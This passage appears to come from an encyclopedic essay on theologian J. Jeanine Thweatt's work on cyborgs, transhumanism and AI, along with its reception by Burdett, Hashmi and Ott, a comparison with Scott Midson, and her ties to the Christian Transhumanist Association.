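Thweatt does not apply these questions to a device in the abstract. A cochlear implant is a useful test, though it is not her example. It picks up sound with a microphone and stimulates the auditory nerve electrically, so its user is a cyborg in the plainest sense. For a woman who lost her hearing at fifty and wants to follow conversation at dinner again, it does very well on the second question, because it lets her respond to her family and to a car coming up behind her.

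The first question is harder to apply, because the same implant can go with different understandings of the person. One clinic may present it as the repair of a defective individual, while another may fit it and encourage the whole family to learn sign language too. So the first question may really be about how people use the device and talk about it.

The second question is also difficult to answer for a deaf child of signing parents. The implant may bring the child closer to hearing people, but if it displaces signing, it may weaken the child's ties to the Deaf community. Thweatt's questions imply that both relationships matter but give the parents no way to weigh them. Her 2011 concern about whose body serves as the standard for a technology would help here, but unfortunately it is not one of the two questions.

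The questions are still better than asking whether a technology is natural or crosses a border, and they rule some technologies out. For example, a device that made its owner more capable but less able to notice anyone else would fail the second question, however much the owner liked it.

Thweatt continued to work on these themes. In the same year, the Christian Transhumanist Association's announcement *J. Jeanine Thweatt to speak at Christian Transhumanist Conference 2018* named her as a featured speaker at the group's first conference, in Nashville. Logos Bible Software lists a later chapter of hers, "Cyborg, Gender, and the Posthuman Self", in the contents of a collection on religion and transhumanism. The chapter opens the part on issues for the future, just before one by Jay Emerson Johnson on whole brain emulation and "disembodied gender".

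### Artificial intelligence

Thweatt has written much less about AI than about bodies. She seems to have written no scholarly work on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Her closest work to the subject is a 2018 chapter on superheroes, cyborgs and artificial intelligences, in a collection edited by Cole-Turner and another of the Samford speakers, Steve Donaldson.

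Thweatt starts with comic-book heroes, observing that in modern stories the hero and villain may have much the same powers and differ only in the hero's determination to stay connected to a human identity. People often wonder whether they will be able to recognise the human in the posthuman, but she thinks it is just as important whether the posthuman will recognise its own humanity. She then turns to the Christian creation story for a model of how a maker should relate to what it makes, and asks whether humans will accept a creator's responsibility for their creations.

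One of her examples is the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which machines called Cylons, some of them human in form, wage war on humanity. One Cylon, Cavil, hates humans and his own humanlike body. Thweatt points out that this hatred is not inherent to Cylons, since others, such as Caprica Six, badly want to be human.

The superhero comparison is less helpful for real AI than for enhanced people. Most superheroes were human before they got their powers, so they have an identity to hold on to. A computer program has no such past, and the Cylons who long to be human do so because scriptwriters wrote them that way. Thweatt's point about responsibility still holds, because people who build a powerful system are answerable for it whether or not it has anything like a human identity.

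Genesis is an awkward model, though, because its creatures disobey almost at once. In 2009 Thweatt was fairly relaxed about that, treating the Fall as a renegotiated border. It would be hard to be as relaxed about a powerful AI renegotiating its border with the people who made it, a comparison Thweatt does not make herself. Anyone who uses the creation story as a guide to building AI has to decide which parts of it to repeat.

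In short posts on the social network Bluesky in late 2025, Thweatt wrote that generative AI cannot replace human relation. She also said she had dropped the research paper from a philosophy course because of citations to works that do not exist. The posts are informal and known from copies on an aggregator site, so they deserve less weight than her published work.

The first comment does not simply follow from her theology, though it sounds like something a theologian of relationships would say. In the Oxford lecture, the relationships that define people include those with nonhumans, and people certainly have dealings with chatbots. So she cannot exclude a chatbot just because it is a machine, and doing so would be strange given her work on cyborgs.

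She could say instead that one relationship is no substitute for another. Her 2009 reading of Eden allows this, since the human there has several kinds of relationship. A man can love his dog without the dog replacing his brother, and a chatbot might likewise have some place in a person's life without replacing a friend. This is an inference from her earlier work, but it would let her keep both her view of the cyborg and her comment about AI.

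Thweatt's comment rules out replacement but leaves many ordinary uses of chatbots open to debate. Her second Oxford question suggests that a chatbot's proper place depends on how it affects a person's ability to respond to other people. Someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with his sister has improved that ability, but he has weakened it if he has the conversation only with the chatbot and never calls her.

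Her decision to drop the research paper because of invented citations depends on how well the system works, unlike her claim about human relation. A better system invents fewer citations, and if they became rare, that reason for dropping the assignment would no longer apply. But a teacher might still want to know whether the student had read anything, since a citation normally records that one person has read another's work and is responding to it. An invented reference has no author, and a student who leaves a real source to the program still hasn't engaged with its author.

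## Reception and place in the field

Other writers have responded mainly to *Cyborg Selves*. Michael Burdett's *Review of "Cyborg Selves"* (2014) appeared in the *Journal of Religion, Media and Digital Culture* two years after the book and is free to read. Burdett was a suitable reviewer because he had worked in aerospace and robotics before becoming an academic and has degrees in engineering, physics and theology, according to his Ian Ramsey Centre staff profile, *Michael Burdett*. He had also written for the 2011 collection that contains Thweatt's chapter on artificial wombs.

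The publisher's page for the book quotes two sentences of praise from Burdett's review in the journal. Burdett credits Thweatt with opening "a significant area of conversation between various contextual theologies and posthumanism" and recommends the book as an introduction. (Contextual theologies start from the situation of a particular group, as feminist and postcolonial theologies do.) This praise leaves open whether her own proposal succeeds. Publishers also quote only what helps to sell a book, so the extract is a poor guide to Burdett's overall verdict.

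The same page has an endorsement by Wesley Wildman, a philosopher and theologian at Boston University, who calls the book "the perfect book" for getting theologians and ethicists started. An endorsement deserves less weight than a review because it is advertising. This one also fits the book rather badly. Wildman describes the posthuman future as "a technological and medical inevitability", but Thweatt's first point is that there is more than one posthuman, and Haraway's version does not depend on new technology.

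Hashmi's 2020 review for Traversing Tradition is independent, though it summarizes more than it criticizes. She found very little Muslim writing on transhumanism, and she thinks Muslims can learn from Christian work on the subject while they develop their own ways of judging it. She thinks the book gives one Christian's perspective rather than the Christian perspective, and she leaves it to theologians to decide whether Thweatt's position is sound doctrine.

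Hashmi's main worry is about Haraway's cyborg. If it dissolves the categories of God, human, animal and machine, she asks, how can anyone still define a human being, a jinn or an angel, or say what unchanging qualities God gave them? Thweatt could answer that God's relationship with a creature makes it what it is, and a Muslim reader might accept that. The last chapter would be harder to accept, because Islam rejects the belief that God became human in Jesus.

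Hashmi also corrects Hughes, who groups Islam with several other religions and attributes to it the idea that belief is enough for salvation, whereas Muslims hold that salvation rests with God alone. Thweatt had asked theologians to be precise about which posthuman they meant, and Hashmi in effect asks transhumanists to be as precise about religions.

### Later scholarship

In *Purifying Dirty Computers* (2024), Kate Ott, who teaches at Garrett-Evangelical Theological Seminary, makes real use of Thweatt's Christology. The article, published in the Heidelberg theology journal *Cursor*, is about race, sex and virtual reality. Much of it discusses *Dirty Computer*, the film the singer Janelle Monáe made to accompany her 2018 album. In the film, a regime calls people "dirty computers" if they look different or refuse to live as it dictates, and wipes their memories. Ott sees the heroine, Jane,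 as a messiah. Jane has a tattoo of a crucified female Christ, and after going through the cleansing she escapes with her lovers by turning the memory-erasing gas on the facility.

According to Ott's summary of *Cyborg Selves*, Thweatt built her Christology from three sources. The first is an essay in which Haraway treats Jesus and Sojourner Truth, the Black abolitionist, as trickster figures who upset settled ideas of who counts as human. The second is the work of Anne Kull, who was writing about cyborgs and the incarnation by 2001, so Thweatt was early in this field but did not found it. The third is the work of the postcolonial theologian Kwok Pui-lan, who describes Jesus as a hybrid. Following Kwok, Thweatt wants to turn Christ from a symbol that served colonisers into a hybrid one. She concludes that the cyborg points to "our kinship with the nonhuman (in all its forms: animal, machine,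 and divinity)".

This helps Ott because a hybrid Christ, who resists a sharp division between human and divine, makes it easier to take a Black, queer android seriously as a Christ figure. But Ott says early on that she relies on other scholars' arguments rather than developing a full one of her own. She applies Thweatt's Christology without testing it, so she does not address the objection that a man in whom God specially dwells might be only a very holy man.

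Towards the end, Ott goes well beyond Thweatt, citing an experiment in which researchers used computer images and matching touches to give people the illusion of having a body of the other sex. The participants' sense of their own gender became more fluid, and they held fewer stereotyped beliefs about their own personalities. Ott hopes that virtual reality can let people "feel, embody, and be other", and so weaken the urge to treat others as lesser. She grants that most people's experience of digital technology is of exploitation.

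In a 2009 post on Eden, Thweatt argued that a relationship needs someone who is both kin and other, which gives a reason for caution here. A man who has spent ten minutes in a virtual woman's body may understand women a little better, but he may also conclude that he now knows what being a woman is like and need not ask. The experiment measured how people saw themselves, not how they treated other people.

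Ott recommends Max Thornton's 2021 dissertation for a fuller discussion of gender and cyborgs, which also brings in disability studies. Disability matters to any theology of the cyborg because people with implants and prostheses are cyborgs in the most literal sense. Ott touches on disability herself when she criticises an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, in which a paralysed woman finds happiness by having her mind uploaded after death, for making technology the solution to physical limits. Thweatt objects to uploading on similar grounds.

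Other writers cite her only in passing. Elaine Graham, a theologian who has written extensively on the posthuman, lists Thweatt with three other writers who have debated Haraway's remark that she would rather be a cyborg than a goddess. ISCAST's *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from an Australian organisation for Christianity and science, includes her in a footnote listing further authors. These mentions show that specialists know of her work, but not that they have adopted or even considered her arguments.

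### Thweatt and Midson

Scott Midson's *Cyborg Theology*, published in late 2017, is a good comparison for Thweatt's book. It grew out of his doctoral research at Manchester, according to the Lincoln Theological Institute's *New book* (2017). Both authors start from Haraway and return to the story of Eden. They also reject the idea that the image of God is a property such as reason, and prefer an account based on relationships.

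Thweatt and Midson use Eden differently. Thweatt draws on the story for support, because God manufactures Adam and the story therefore already has a cyborg in it. Midson is more interested in how the story has affected the people who inherited it. Jeffrey Appel explains in *Cyborg Theology*, a 2018 review in Reading Religion, that Midson thinks the dominant reading presents humans as fixed and authentic and denies this standing to nearly everything else in creation. This reading can influence people without their noticing. Thweatt's argument depends on readers caring what Genesis says, but Midson's approach is also useful to readers who give Genesis no authority, since a story can shape attitudes to technology whether or not it is true.

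Midson also goes further than Thweatt in moving humans out of the center. He counts anyone who lives among information systems as a cyborg, even without an implant, and he wants an approach that gives no group of actors priority. On this view, Thweatt's description of Christ as the "ultimate human" is a step backwards because it makes a human being the measure of things again. She could reply that Christ is the measure because he is good, not because he is human.

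Midson's position also has a problem. If a patient and a ventilator are equally important actors, it is hard to say why anyone should judge the ventilator by what it does for the patient. Calling them both parts of a cyborg does not help, since a bad ventilator is as much a part as a good one. Thweatt's use of "cyborg" has the same problem, because she too thinks people have always been hybrids, but she at least adds two questions for judging a technology, which are more useful to a hospital chaplain than a general principle of equality among actors.

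Appel mainly criticizes Midson for saying little about politics, although Haraway's cyborg was political from the start. Thweatt does better here by connecting Christ's hybridity with colonial power, which is why Ott could apply her work to race and sexuality. Midson is probably closer to Haraway in refusing any single ideal of the human, but Thweatt shares more of Haraway's desire for the cyborg to change how people live.

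### The Christian Transhumanist Association

Thweatt has criticised transhumanism but has also been involved with Christian transhumanists. The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Announcing the Academic Advisory Council* lists her as one of seven members, along with Cole-Turner, Hughes and Ted Peters, whose pessimism about transhumanism she had criticised in 2009. She was also on the programme for the association's first conference, held on 25 August 2018 at Lipscomb University.

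The council seat seems to involve little work. According to ISCAST, the association's director, Micah Redding, invited the council's members early in the association's history. ISCAST also reports that the council does not meet regularly, though its members are occasionally in touch. One of the paper's authors is the association's vice president, so this is partly an insider's account.

A seat on the council does not require agreement either. Peters, who is a member, interviewed Redding for the organisation AI and Faith. He ended a modified version of the interview, published by Patheos as *Religious Transhumanism 4. Evangelical?* (2023), by calling transhumanism naive about the human capacity for evil. He thinks humanity is as likely to destroy itself as to enjoy unlimited progress. Thweatt can likewise hold her view about uploading as a member, especially as the association endorses no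 particular technology.

The association does share some of Thweatt's concerns. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it opposes any transhumanism that would "lift up some at the expense of others", and wants to bring relational values into the wider movement. Thweatt had complained in 2009 that transhumanists were too individualistic. But the association's statement of principles links the image of God to the human impulse to explore and discover, which is closer to a functional interpretation than to her relational one. Redding prefers the phrase "creative and relational" and agrees with the theologian Philip Hefner that humans are God's "created co-creators". Midson criticises Hefner's idea for keeping human autonomy and creativity at the centre.

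David Winyard, an engineer who wrote his doctoral dissertation on Christianity and transhumanism, is a sharper critic of the association. In *Transhumanism*, Winyard (2020) objects that it has hardly any theology. He notes that it has no statement of faith, only a five-point affirmation, and that most Christians already believe the first four points. He had himself worked for years as an engineer trying to improve the world without thinking of himself as a transhumanist.

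In the fifth point of its 2016 affirmation, the Christian Transhumanist Association said that technology, together with following Christ, "will empower us to become more human". No member Winyard asked could explain the phrase. He argues that if it means recovering from the Fall, that is the work of the Holy Spirit and no technology can do it. If it means gaining new abilities, he argues, Christians have been doing that for centuries, and by that standard nearly everyone is a transhumanist.

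The association's defenders reply that it exists for conversation. The association announced the affirmation as a short statement to start discussion, written after consulting theologians, and its FAQ calls differences of opinion "a good thing". The association also describes its transhumanism as "centered on Christ". Redding adds that Christians have always relied on technology, from the bread and wine of communion to hospitals and the printing press, and should recognise it as part of their calling as people made in God's image.

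This is a fair defence of a discussion group, which does not need a creed. It works less well for a body that also wants to renew people's faith and, according to ISCAST, welcomes even atheists who value Jesus's teaching. Redding's examples also support Winyard, because people can approve of hospitals without using the word "transhumanist". The current affirmation omits the disputed phrase and says that technology, together with following Christ, can help people "grow into" their identity as bearers of God's image. This wording is more modest and more recognisably Christian, but still doesn't explain how technology helps.

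Thweatt's work suggests a better answer to Winyard's dilemma than the association has given. If relationships define what a human is, a technology might make people more human by making them better able to respond to one another. This change would be neither salvation nor merely a new ability. Thweatt does not seem to have offered this argument in the association's defence.

Winyard does not mention Thweatt, but his reading of Genesis challenges hers. She had asked how eating the fruit could be wholly bad if it brought knowledge. Winyard points out that God gave the command and stated the penalty before the Fall, so Adam and Eve already knew, in a weak sense, what good and evil were. By eating, they gained personal experience of evil, which God had not wanted for them. On this reading the fruit taught them nothing they needed, so Thweatt would have to show that they gained something more.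 She and Winyard agree about the body, however. He thinks God's judgement that creation was "very good" covers bodily life, and that Christ's resurrection confirms it.

Christian opinion is divided well beyond this association. In 2020, the American Scientific Affiliation's *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith* published Winyard's article in a special issue he co-edited, which also included "A Theological Embrace of Transhuman and Posthuman Beings".

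### Church scholars and journalists

Winyard suspects that the association's minimal theology comes from Redding's background in the Churches of Christ. The movement behind those churches traditionally rejected formal creeds, so someone raised in them might see nothing odd in a Christian group without a statement of faith. Thweatt shares that background but does not necessarily share Redding's views. She has kept up her links with scholars from those churches, organising sessions on science and technology for the Christian Scholars Conference, where she gave her 2007 paper. Her audience there included academics from her tradition who might never attend a conference on transhumanism.

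ReligionLink, a service for journalists who cover religion, lists her as a source on artificial intelligence, technology and several broader subjects. Its short entry covers only her seat on the advisory council and *Cyborg Selves*. She has published little on AI, so a reporter would probably learn more by asking her about implants or what Christians mean by a human being than about chatbots.
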